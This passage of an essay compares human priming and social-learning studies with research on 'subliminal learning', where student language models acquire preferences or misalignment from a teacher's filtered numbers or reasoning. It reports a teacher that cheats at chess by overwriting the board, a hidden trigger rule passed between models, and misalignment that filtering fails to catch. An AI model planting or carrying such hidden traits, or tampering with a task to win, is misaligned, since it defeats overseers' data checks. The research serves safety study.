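| Replications by independent teams | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

The original studies reported an average effect of 0.72. The confidence interval for the independent replications ran from about −0.03 to 0.03, which is hard to reconcile with even a small average effect.

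It may seem suspicious that not one of 52 studies succeeded, since chance alone should produce some successes. If there is no real effect, each study has about a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the predicted direction. The chance that all 52 miss is

0.975⁵² ≈ 0.27

If none of the effects were real, we would expect no successes about a quarter of the time. That result would be almost impossible if the effects were real and of moderate size. The median replication had 126 participants, and a study of that size would detect an effect of 0.37 slightly more than half the time, so 52 such studies should have produced more than two dozen successes.

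Defenders of social priming have suggested that independent researchers lack the necessary skill, or that the effects depend on subtle features of the setting or culture. Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, and all of them would have had to lack this skill. If the effects depended on setting or culture, the results should have varied more than chance would predict, but chance explained virtually all of the variation among the independent studies.

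Original authors' successes may reflect selective publication, with researchers more likely to publish replications of their own work when they succeed. Of the 12 successful replications, 11 were not preregistered, meaning that the researchers hadn't publicly committed to their methods and analysis beforehand. Successful replications also tended to be smaller, with a median of 60 participants, compared with 132 for unsuccessful ones. The original authors may also know something useful about the procedure, but if so, they haven't described it well enough for others to use.

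The 70 replications are not a random sample of social priming research. Researchers may have chosen findings that were famous or that they already doubted, and other effects could be more reliable. But the review covers too many findings for a few unlucky choices to explain its results.

### How a meta-analysis can find an effect that replications don't

In *Priming Behavior* (2023), Dai, Yang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They combined 862 effects from 351 studies and found an average effect size of 0.37. The average stayed positive after several statistical adjustments for missing studies, and they concluded that priming has a moderate and stable effect on behaviour.

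Selective publication can explain how careful researchers reach such different answers. Suppose that a prime has no effect at all, and that research teams run 1,000 experiments with 30 people in each of two groups. The groups will still differ slightly by chance. The standard error of the effect size is about

√(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 0.26

A result is therefore significant when the groups differ by at least about 0.52 standard deviations. About 25 of the 1,000 experiments will reach significance in the predicted direction, with an average effect of about 0.60. If journals publish only those 25, a meta-analysis will produce an estimate of about 0.60 even though the true effect is zero. If they also publish 15 typical nonsignificant results, the average falls to about 0.37, which is what Dai and colleagues found.

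Collecting more of these studies would only make the wrong average more precise. A preregistered replication avoids much of the problem, because the researchers commit to their methods and analysis before they know the result and usually publish it either way.

This can happen even if researchers haven't hidden 960 failed experiments. If they measure five unrelated outcomes and report whichever one works, the chance of a false success rises from 2.5% to about 12%. Excluding inconvenient participants, or adding more until the result becomes significant, also raises it. Researchers can do all this without being dishonest, since it's easy to find a good reason for each decision after seeing the data.

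Dai and colleagues knew about the problem and tried to adjust for it. But such methods have to guess what is missing from the pattern in the available results. Mac Giolla and colleagues note that how well the methods work depends on unknowns, such as how often researchers in the field changed their analyses to get a significant result.

According to *Priming*, another post on the Replication Index blog, only three of the meta-analysis's 224 reports were preregistered, and the average effect in the preregistered studies was 0.02. One adjustment for small studies lowered the overall average to 0.29. About 84% of the effects came from primes that people could see, and only 38% came from studies that used a step-by-step interview to check what participants had noticed.

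These criticisms come from a writer who considers the whole field discredited, and three preregistered reports are not many. Still, they agree closely with the evidence from the 52 independent replications. The large share of visible primes also matters whatever the true average is, because someone who reads words about achievement and then works harder may be consciously acting on the suggestion.

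Selective publication has probably affected masked priming research too, but it explains the effects less convincingly there than in social priming. A third of the categorisation results that Van den Bussche and colleagues combined were unpublished, and Dai and colleagues, summarising earlier meta-analyses, report no significant link between sample size and effect size in masked priming research. In social priming, the effects mostly vanish when other researchers run larger studies.

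Some visible reminders surely influence what people do. But no social priming effect has yet passed the kind of test that masked number priming passes routinely. In 2012, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming in a bestselling book, urged leading researchers in the field to run such a test. According to Replication Index, a joint study of 400 people would have had about a 98% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.40, but the collaboration never happened.

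### Advertising and self-help tapes

The most famous claim about subliminal influence is now generally regarded as a hoax. In 1957, the American market researcher James Vicary announced that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen during films, too briefly for the audience to notice. He said that popcorn sales had risen by 58% and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. Vicary never published the details, and in 1962 he admitted that he had collected too little data to mean anything.

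By the 1980s, companies were selling audio tapes that they said would improve memory or self-esteem through messages hidden under music or the sound of waves. Greenwald and three colleagues tested some of these tapes in 1991, in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*. Volunteers who wanted the promised benefits listened for a month, but the researchers had switched some of the labels, so a person who thought they had a memory tape might have a self-esteem tape.

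The hidden messages had no effect. People's memory and self-esteem scores generally rose whichever tape they had used, as often happens when people expect to improve. The visible label influenced what people believed. More than a third thought they had improved in the particular way the label promised, even though the tape might have been made for something else.

*Beyond Vicary's Fantasies*, a 2006 paper by Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus, provided better evidence for subliminal advertising. The researchers flashed the name of an iced tea, Lipton Ice, while participants did an unrelated computer task, then asked them which of two drinks they would like. The flashes made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were already thirsty. A 2011 follow-up found that the effect also depended on which brands people habitually drank.

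This claim is much more modest than Vicary's. The hidden name influenced only a choice between two drinks that people could have wanted anyway, and it didn't make anyone thirsty. Even so, people chose well after the flashes, when the effect of a masked word should have faded. Karremans and Stroebe also took part in the follow-up, so it isn't independent confirmation. In social priming, replications have nearly always succeeded when the original researchers took part and failed when they didn't.

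## Do people absorb attitudes and habits from others by incidental exposure?

Reading a few words doesn't seem to change how people behave, at least in independent replications. But people spend years watching how others treat each other and hearing how they talk, and hardly any of this is deliberate teaching. This long exposure is the human situation most like training one model on another's outputs, because someone already has the trait and the learner sees only what that person does.

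### Attitudes picked up from body language

Weisbuch, Pauker and Ambady (2009), in *The Subtle Transmission of Race Bias via Televised Nonverbal Behavior*, asked whether television viewers pick up racial attitudes from the way characters behave towards each other. They took clips of 30 characters from 11 popular American shows, removed the sound and cropped each of these characters out. White students who had never seen the shows then rated how warmly the other people on screen treated the missing character, from −3 to 3. White characters averaged 0.16 and Black characters −0.04. What others said to the characters did not differ reliably between the two groups.

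The researchers then ran two experiments, with 62 and 35 white participants. Some watched silent clips in which people were warm to white characters and cold to Black ones, and the rest watched clips with the opposite pattern. They all then took the Implicit Association Test in what they thought was a separate study. The first group associated white faces with positive words more strongly than the second did, by about 0.5 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.8 in the other.

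A further experiment with 56 people added a control group, who watched clips in which everyone was treated equally warmly. Compared with that group, people who saw the clips favouring white characters had warmer associations with white faces, but not colder associations with Black faces. They also didn't report more prejudice. So the clips seem mainly to have made viewers warmer towards whichever group was treated more warmly.

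To test whether viewers could spot the pattern, the researchers told 22 other people that the clips contained one and asked which characters were treated better. Half answered correctly, as expected from guessing, even though they knew to look for a pattern. But at least 17 would have had to be right for the result to differ significantly from chance. If viewers could really identify the pattern 65% of the time, a test this small would detect it only about one time in six.

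The attitude results are fragile too. The main findings of the survey of shows and the first two experiments all had p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, just below the usual cutoff for significance. Real effects tested with adequate samples usually produce much smaller values.

No independent team seems to have directly replicated the original study. The closest is *Bias Contagion Across Racial Group Boundaries* (Meyers, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the original. In it, 91 Asian and Pacific Islander students watched white characters being either unfriendly or friendly to Black characters. Both groups also watched the same friendly scenes between white characters. Those who saw the unfriendly version showed more pro-white bias on the association test, by a little under half a standard deviation.

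Each student also talked on camera to a Black or white experimenter. Students who had seen the unfriendly clips seemed less friendly only when the conversation turned to race, and that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They were no less friendly to Black experimenters than to white ones, so they had not simply copied the behaviour on screen. Meyers and colleagues suggest that the students had learned to expect interracial conversations to be uncomfortable.

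According to PsyPost's *If you demonstrate that black lives matter others will too*, a 2015 paper by a different team, including Dana Carney, found that people held fewer stereotypes about Black Americans after watching a white American smile at a Black American and stand closer to them. The political scientist Diana Mutz told Scientific American that the 2009 findings did not necessarily reflect how people respond to whole programmes, where other things might outweigh such a subtle influence. Weisbuch and colleagues did find that students who regularly watched the more biased shows had more pro-white bias (a correlation of 0.28 among 53 people), but people may also choose shows that suit their attitudes.

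Young children seem to pick up social preferences from very little exposure. Skinner, Meltzoff and Olson (2017), in *"Catching" Social Bias*, showed four- and five-year-olds a 30-second video twice. In it, two women greeted two others with identical words, but smiled and leaned towards one of them and scowled at the other. Of 67 children, 67% then preferred the woman who got the smiles, and 66% thought she should have a toy. In their preregistered second experiment, with 81 children, the figures were 75% and 69%. Children were also more likely to copy an action by that woman's friend (62%), though they did not reliably like the friend better (56%).

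But the researchers left out any child who couldn't say which woman the actors liked more, so the remaining children had noticed the bias. The effects were slightly weaker when the excluded children were counted. The experiments show that children adopt an attitude nobody has put into words, but not that they do so without awareness.

### Watching someone else choose

*Transmission of social bias through observational learning* (Schultner, Lindström and colleagues, 2024) used a design that resembles the owl experiment more closely. Some participants, the demonstrators, read descriptions that flattered one group of players and disparaged another. They then repeatedly chose between two players, one from each group, and found out whether the chosen player shared money with them. Other participants, the observers, watched up to 160 of one demonstrator's choices and their outcomes, then chose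 players themselves for a cash bonus. The observers never saw the descriptions, just as the student model's training data doesn't include its teacher's instruction.

Both groups of players shared equally often, so the observers had no good reason to favour either. In the first experiment, the 290 observers still slightly favoured the group that the demonstrators had read good things about. When the researchers selected more biased demonstrators, who chose that group 63% of the time, observers chose it 61% of the time.

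The researchers explain this with a model in which an observer updates a player's value after each choice:

new value = old value + α(R − old value) + κ(A − old value)

R is 1 if the player shares and 0 if not. A is 1 if the demonstrator picks that player. The learning rates α and κ set how much each piece of information counts, and on average the players' sharing counted about twice as much as the demonstrators' choices. Suppose a player's value is 0.5, α is 0.2 and κ is 0.1. If the demonstrator picks this player and gets nothing, the value falls to 0.45. Without the last term it would have fallen to 0.40, so being picked offsets half the drop.

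Observers accordingly thought that the favoured group had shared more often, by 3.5 percentage points in the first experiment. They did not notice that the demonstrators favoured it, but this bias was slight and so easy to miss. In a later experiment with strongly biased demonstrators, observers noticed the bias and still took on the preference. They took it on even when the researchers told them that a computer was choosing at random.

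The effect appeared in all six experiments, which included 1,550 people in total, but one team ran them all. *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning* describes a similar experiment, in which observers' bias again tracked the bias of the demonstrator they watched.

### Hair length and kindness

Those observers had many choices to learn from, but in the 1980s Pawel Lewicki claimed that people can unknowingly learn a link between appearance and character from just a few examples. Participants saw faces with descriptions of the people's personalities, and hair length was paired with a trait such as kindness. If the short-haired people had been the kind ones, participants later took longer to decide whether a short-haired person was kind. Lewicki proposed that people answer more slowly when they have relevant information in memory to consult.

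If that were right, a handful of acquaintances could leave someone with a lasting prejudice about hair. But slower answers are an odd sign of learning, since people get faster in most of the tasks described earlier. *Implicit Covariation Learning* (Hendrickx and De Houwer, 1997) also reviews exact and modified replications under tight experimental control, which produced little evidence for the effect. Other procedures produced this kind of learning more easily, so the review doesn't rule out that people learn such links unknowingly. But Lewicki's experiments are a poor basis for believing that a few examples are enough.

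### Accents and gestures

People also start to pronounce words more like whoever they are talking to. *Measuring phonetic convergence in speech production* (Pardo, 2013) reviews experiments in which pairs of strangers worked out a route on a map, so that both kept naming the same landmarks. Other listeners then heard recordings of one speaker saying a landmark's name before and during the conversation, and judged which sounded more like the partner's. The speakers' pronunciation became more alike as the conversation went on, and some of the similarity remained afterwards. College roommates also converged modestly over an academic year.

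People can pick up features of another person's speech without intending to. In *How much imitation is there in a shadowing task?*, people who simply repeated recorded words moved towards the speaker's pronunciation. Telling people to imitate the speaker made the effect larger while they were listening, but not when they read words aloud afterwards. In *Repeat what after whom?*, participants shifted towards other dialects despite instructions not to alter their speech, although the change listeners could hear was small.

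Many studies have found convergence when listeners judge overall similarity. Measurements of particular features of speech are much less consistent. One study found that speakers converged most on the vowels in "cat" and "father", while another found that speakers diverged on the same vowels. In an experiment where 20 people repeated 80 words, listeners heard convergence, but average measurements of duration, pitch and vowel quality showed none. Pardo suspects that many studies of a single feature find nothing and go unpublished, so the published measurements probably make convergence look more reliable than it is.

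People also copy gestures. In a 1999 experiment by Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh, students worked beside a stranger who kept either shaking a foot or rubbing their face, and the students did more of whichever they saw. Meyers and colleagues cite evidence that people mimic members of their own group more, and some speakers make their accent less like another person's to distance themselves.

### Words from chatbots

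People now also talk to machines with their own verbal habits. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" unusually often, and Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words typical of language models had become more common in talks at machine-learning conferences. This increase may not reflect learning, though, because some speakers may have been reading from notes that a chatbot wrote.

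Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, avoided most of this problem by analysing podcasts, and their data now run to April 2026. They used software to pick out about 825,000 episodes of unscripted conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favoured, they built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

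In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" rose to about 44% above the comparison (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%) between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The rise was weaker in a general sample of podcasts, and "delve" declined slightly in sports podcasts.

Use of "delve" then fell, and by 2026 it was below the comparison in most categories. The decline began around when people started to recognise the word as a mark of AI writing and newer models began using it less. Speakers may have dropped the habit once they knew where it came from, or they may have just heard the word less often, and the data can't distinguish between the two. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common.

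The same researchers ran a preregistered experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". Participants then did unrelated puzzles for three minutes and described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people said they had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

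Yakura and colleagues take this as a sign that the words had become entrenched. But three minutes is short, and participants already knew both words, so longer-lasting priming could explain the result equally well. The awareness check was an open-ended question, and in the surveillance task a question of that kind missed many people who were partly aware. Some participants may also have kept using "mug" on purpose, because it had just worked in the game and they thought another player would have to understand them.

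### Where the trait is in the material

In all of these studies, the trait can be seen or heard. Viewers may not realise that most of the scowls are directed at Black characters, but each scowl is on the screen and has its usual meaning. Observers see people choose between groups, and later come to favour one of those same groups themselves. Anyone who suspected a bias or a verbal habit could check for it, as Weisbuch and colleagues did with ratings and Yakura and colleagues did by counting words.

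Vowels are a partial exception, because a vowel usually means nothing by itself. People who hear a speaker's vowel come to pronounce it more like the speaker, but they don't pick up an unrelated trait such as the speaker's taste in animals.

No human study appears to have shown a trait passing from one person to another through material as unrelated to it as the owl-loving model's numbers. This is partly because nobody seems to have published a test, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could ask owl lovers and other people to write lists of numbers, have volunteers memorise the lists, and then ask the volunteers to name their favourite animal. They would need a large sample and would have to rule out ordinary associations, such as cat lovers writing more nines. Still, there is little reason to expect a positive result. Even pleasant pictures rarely change what people like when people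 don't consciously see them, and no two people start out as copies of each other, whereas the owl-loving teacher and its student did.

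## Can a neural network acquire a trait from data that never mentions it?

The owl experiment comes from *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues. It showed that a language model can acquire another model's preferences, or its tendency to behave harmfully, by training on numbers, code or mathematical reasoning that the other model generated. This happened even after the researchers had removed every reference to the trait that they could find. Nature published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

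### The experiments

Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned each student on a teacher's filtered outputs, as described earlier. They gave some teachers their trait by fine-tuning rather than with a system prompt. They then asked each student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the published study, students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite gave the same answers 12% of the time. This comparison group is needed because training on thousands of lists of numbers could by itself change which animal a model names.

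Other researchers have found the same effect in smaller models. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. The model then continued 15,000 lists of numbers, and 14,853 of its responses passed the format check. A student trained on up to 10,000 of these responses answered "cat" 91.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% for a student whose teacher was unprompted and 3.1% for the original model.

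Misalignment also transferred. Cloud and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher, after removing numbers with bad associations such as 666, and the student gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In a more realistic version, a teacher that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code wrote out its reasoning for maths problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The student trained on this reasoning still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

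The preferences for animals and trees that Cloud and colleagues studied were deliberately simple traits. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes three of the original researchers, tested more complicated ones. In one experiment, they trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. In another, the teacher cheated at a chess game it could win only by tampering, for example by overwriting the position on the board, and the student was trained only on the teacher's numbers.

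| What the student acquired | Student of a teacher with the trait | Student of a comparison teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a particular animal or tree (Cloud and colleagues) | Over 60% | 12% |
| Naming cats (Li and colleagues) | 91.1% | 2.9% |
| Counting letters correctly (Dubiński and colleagues) | 44.1% | 26.6% |
| Trying to cheat at chess (Dubiński and colleagues) | 58.3% | 7.3% at most |

Student models can also acquire a rule about when to show a behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French if a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. After training on numbers the teacher generated, a student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none of those with a man's name.

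The effect also occurs in models that process images. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) had teachers count coloured shapes in a picture and write numbers from a range that depended on the count. Students trained on these pictures and numbers became up to about 10 percentage points more likely to choose photos of the teacher's favourite animal, a much smaller change than in the experiments with text.

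### Looking for the trait in the data

The filters might have missed clues, such as extra nines for a cat's nine lives, or the word "cat" spelled out in the numerical codes that computers use for letters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, had another language model look for such clues, including the number of hours that cats sleep. The preference still transferred after they removed every list the model flagged.

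Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait by reading many of the examples themselves, asking language models to classify them, and placing examples in a model's prompt to see whether in-context learning would reveal it. None of these methods reliably found it. So data that changes a model's preferences through training may have no reliable effect when the model only reads it. The trait also mostly failed to pass to students built from a different model, which would be surprising if the numbers contained a clue that any good reader could use.

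Still, the teacher's system prompt measurably affects the numbers it writes. Hu and colleagues measured how well an untrained copy of the model predicted numbers from teachers told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The copy's average loss was 0.523 with an empty system prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's prompt. When they searched for the system prompt that best fitted each set of numbers, 18 of 20 searches produced a prompt naming the right animal.

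In the human experiment with four-digit numbers, anyone who suspected that repeated digits were rare could have checked by counting them. The known ways of finding the trace in a neural network's training data rely on the model that produced it.

### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the transfer. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's parameters then change slightly as it acquires a trait. If the student takes one small enough gradient step towards the teacher's output on any input, that step cannot move the student's parameters away from the teacher's.

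Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument in one line:

student's first step ∝ JᵀJΔ

Here Δ is the change in the teacher's parameters, and J records how much each output responds to each parameter. JΔ is therefore approximately the difference between the teacher's and the student's outputs. Multiplying by Jᵀ converts that difference into the parameter changes that would reduce it. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

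Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's step points at least partly towards the teacher, unless the two models' outputs are the same, in which case the student doesn't move.

A model with two parameters illustrates this. Its output is the first parameter times the first input number, plus the second parameter times the second. The teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and the teacher then moves to d = (1, 1). For an input x, the student's step is proportional to (d·x)x.

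| Input x | Teacher's output, d·x | Direction of the student's step | Overlap with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 1.2 | (1.2, 0.24) | 1.44 |
| (1, −0.2) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.16) | 0.64 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The squared distance between the two models is 2 at the start. With a step size of 0.1, the first input reduces it to about 1.73 and the second to about 1.88. The theorem requires a small step because a large one can overshoot the teacher and increase the distance. With a step size of 2, the first input would move the student to (2.4, 0.48) and increase the squared distance to 2.23.

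Now suppose that the first parameter controls how formally the model writes, and the second controls how much it likes owls. The input (1, −0.2) moves the student closer to the teacher overall but makes it like owls less. Hatami and colleagues' method of splitting a step into two parts shows why:

(0.8, −0.16) = 0.32 × (1, 1) + (0.48, −0.48)

The part of the step that points towards the teacher raises the second parameter by 0.32, but the rest lowers it by 0.48. Moving towards the teacher overall therefore doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire any particular trait.

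More training on the same input would not help. The student would end up at about (0.77, −0.15), where its output would match the teacher's exactly but its preference for owls would still be lower than at the start. Training on both (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) until the outputs matched would instead bring it to (1, 1), the only pair of parameters that fits both. What a student acquires therefore depends on which of the teacher's changes affect the outputs it imitates.

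Zhang and Chen found the same thing in real networks. They trained image classifiers to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then retrained a copy of each, the teacher, to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started as the unaltered classifier and was trained only to match the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. Small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion. In a very narrow network of a simpler type, the student made the swap about 41% as often as its teacher, and wider versions passed on less. Simulated quantum networks passed on nearly all of the confusion.

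The theorem also covers only one small step, while ordinary training takes many. After the first step, the student is no longer at the shared starting point, and its later steps need not point the same way. In addition, when the teacher is a language model, most students learn from words or numbers drawn at random from its probabilities. A single example can therefore pull a student in the wrong direction, even if the average pull is towards the teacher.

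This randomness can make a large difference. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random parameters, a task that no language model could have seen before. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated word lists and answers explained 38% when it learned from the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each point. When it learned only from the words the teacher produced, it explained 0%, although it learned the correct answer format. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually require tens of thousands of examples.

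### Learning digits from images of noise

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a much simpler network that recognises handwritten digits, so it is not limited to language models. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had earlier found that a student network could learn to recognise a 3 from a teacher's outputs on images of the other digits, whereas Cloud and colleagues trained their student without any images of digits.

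One experiment uses a network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. This also changes the extra outputs, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts with the teacher's original random parameters and learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. Its training includes no digit images, labels or digit outputs from the teacher, yet it can then recognise handwritten digits far more often than chance.

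*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports 100 runs of a version with three extra outputs. Students recognised 55% of digits on average, with individual results ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%. Li and colleagues obtained 75% with 20 extra outputs and a smaller network, but only 9.5% when the student started from different random parameters.

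Li and colleagues also tested which part of the network had to change. When they froze the hidden layer and trained only the extra outputs, the student did no better than before training. It scored 73% when they froze the outputs and trained only the hidden layer. To match the teacher's extra outputs, the student's hidden layer has to behave more like the teacher's. The student's digit outputs use the same layer, so they improve too.

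Kitkana and Arora used this experiment to examine what happens after the first step. At each of about 300 steps, they compared the direction the student was moving with the direction that would most improve its digit recognition. The two directions pointed partly the same way on 78% of steps, but the average angle between them was about 89.6 degrees, just under a right angle.

They then removed only the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition. The students learned to match the extra outputs just as well, but they recognised only 10% of digits. A tiny bias, repeated over hundreds of steps, therefore caused essentially all of what the students had learned about digits. This is strong evidence for the theorem's explanation in a small network, but it doesn't show that the same process dominates in a large language model.

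### Rare tokens and entangled numbers

The theorem explains why a student might move towards its teacher, but not which parts of a list of numbers cause the move. Simon Schrodi and colleagues proposed that a small number of "divergence tokens" are responsible. If an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher both continue the same list, they will usually predict the same next token. Their predictions would differ at only a few positions, and those positions hold most of the information about which animal the teacher loves.

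Schrodi and colleagues tested this by excluding the divergence tokens from the student's training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this removed most of the transfer. The result shows where the signal is, but not why a particular choice of number should make a student like owls.

Amir Zur and colleagues suggested that some numbers are "entangled" with some animals. A language model computes the probabilities of all its tokens from the same internal values, so a change that makes one token more likely can also change the probability of an unrelated one. In their example, raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of "087". A teacher model that favors owls would therefore produce "087" slightly more often, and a student model that learned to produce "087" would become more likely to produce "owl".

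They tested this by putting 087 in a model's prompt and found that it could make the model favour owls. This is striking because Cloud and colleagues' number lists did not reliably reveal a trait when placed in a prompt. Perhaps ordinary lists contain too few of the right numbers.

But entanglement can't be the whole explanation, because students still acquired the preference when Schrodi and colleagues excluded entangled tokens from the training data. Blank and colleagues add that a simple link between a number and the word "cat" doesn't explain why their students never answered "cat" when asked for their least favourite animal.

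### A direction inside the model

Blank and colleagues looked for the trait in the student's activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it processes text. Researchers can often change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to these values. A vector might make the model more cheerful, for example, or make it talk like a pirate.

They calculated a teacher vector by running the model with a cat-loving prompt and with a neutral one, then averaging the difference in its activations. They calculated a student vector the same way, using the model before and after fine-tuning. The student's activations moved steadily towards the teacher vector during training. In a student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, the similarity between the two vectors stayed at about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

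Blank and colleagues intervened on both models to test whether the vector causes the preference, since similarity alone doesn't show that it does. When they added the student vector to the original model, it named cats more often without any training. When they undid the change along that vector in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. They also removed the teacher vector from a prompted teacher while it wrote its numbers, and those numbers passed on almost none of the preference. Numbers from a model with the teacher vector but no cat-loving prompt did pass it on.

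On this account, data unrelated to a trait can teach it because a steering vector affects everything the teacher writes. The vector makes the teacher talk about cats when asked about animals, and it also shifts the teacher's choice of numbers in ways that have nothing to do with cats. Filtering removes any mention of cats but leaves the shifted numbers. The easiest way for the student to reproduce those numbers is to learn something close to the vector, which also changes its answers about animals. Students even learned random vectors from their teachers' data that had no recognisable effect on what the models said.

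The account also predicts that if adding an animal's vector to a model doesn't make it prefer that animal, training on the teacher's numbers won't either. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two effects had a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students didn't acquire those preferences. The peacock vector worked, but students acquired the preference only when the researchers trained them for ten passes through the data instead of two.

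The steering-vector account has the best experimental support of the three and is compatible with Schrodi and colleagues' finding, because the vector could make differently biased teachers diverge at those few tokens. But Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector doesn't reproduce or remove the whole preference. The account also works less well for skills. Dubiński and colleagues searched for the vector that would best improve letter counting, and it raised accuracy from 27% to 49%, while their best student reached 60%. On the task of predicting a random network, the best vector matched the student on familiar kinds of input but did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

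Even for animals, it isn't always clear that the student has acquired a preference. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named cats in 42% of answers and students of cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Both groups seem to have become more likely to mention cats, whatever their teacher's attitude. With owls and the colour crimson, however, only students of teachers that loved them often named them as favourites or, in the case of owls, named them at all. A rise in how often a student names an animal is therefore weak evidence that it has taken on its teacher's attitude, unless researchers also test students of a teacher with the opposite attitude.

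## How robust is this transfer between networks?

Researchers have reproduced subliminal learning much more easily than social priming. Several independent teams have found it in open models, often with large effects. But it can disappear after seemingly minor changes, such as a different LoRA adapter rank or different wording in a standard prompt.

### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 lists of numbers at many LoRA ranks. Transfer was weak at the lowest ranks, rose to a peak and then fell. A preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, while preferences for eagles and wolves peaked at much higher ranks. A preference for dolphins never transferred. Nothing transferred under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

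However, all of their comparisons between ranks used the same step size. In the LoRA formula, BA is a sum of r simple pieces, so a low-rank addition tends to change the model less at any given step size. When Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the step size separately for each rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the rise at low ranks disappeared. Transfer was strongest at rank 1, even for dolphins, and declined steadily as the rank increased.

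Full fine-tuning also worked, but it needed far more data.

| Teacher's favourite | How the student was trained | Lists of numbers | Answers naming the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | LoRA, rank 1 | 25,800 | 87% |
| Cat | Full fine-tuning | 25,800 | 3% |
| Cat | LoRA, rank 128 | 10,000 | 0% |
| Cat | LoRA, rank 128, with a penalty on large changes | 10,000 | 78% |
| Owl | Full fine-tuning | 1,000,000 | 86% |

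Feng and colleagues suggest that a high-rank student, which has many adjustable parameters, can memorise the lists if there are few of them. A more constrained student has to find a simple change that fits all the lists, and the teacher's preference is such a change. Adding more lists has a similar effect because each new one makes memorising harder. High-rank students picked up less of the teacher's preference from 10,000 lists repeated 40 times than from 25,800 different lists shown twice.

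In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got transfer from full fine-tuning with only 10,000 lists. Their student was a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of small open models. Transfer occurred only with plain gradient descent, the simple update rule described at the start. AdamW, a more common method that adapts the step size for each parameter, produced none at any of eight settings. The successful students also got much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their loss rose by roughly 1 to 4, so the typical probability they gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 3 to 55.

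Subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA, but LoRA makes it much easier to produce with a modest amount of data. Feng and colleagues reported each student's results at the step size that gave the most transfer. A developer would be more likely to choose the step size at which the student best predicted new lists. When the researchers used that criterion, cat and dolphin preferences still transferred at low LoRA ranks, but owl and dog preferences transferred little at any rank.

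### Dependence on the training prompt

Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depends on the prompt, and this finding has held up better. Qwen2.5-7B's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. This prompt normally appears before every list of numbers when student models are trained, and again when researchers ask them about their favourite animal.

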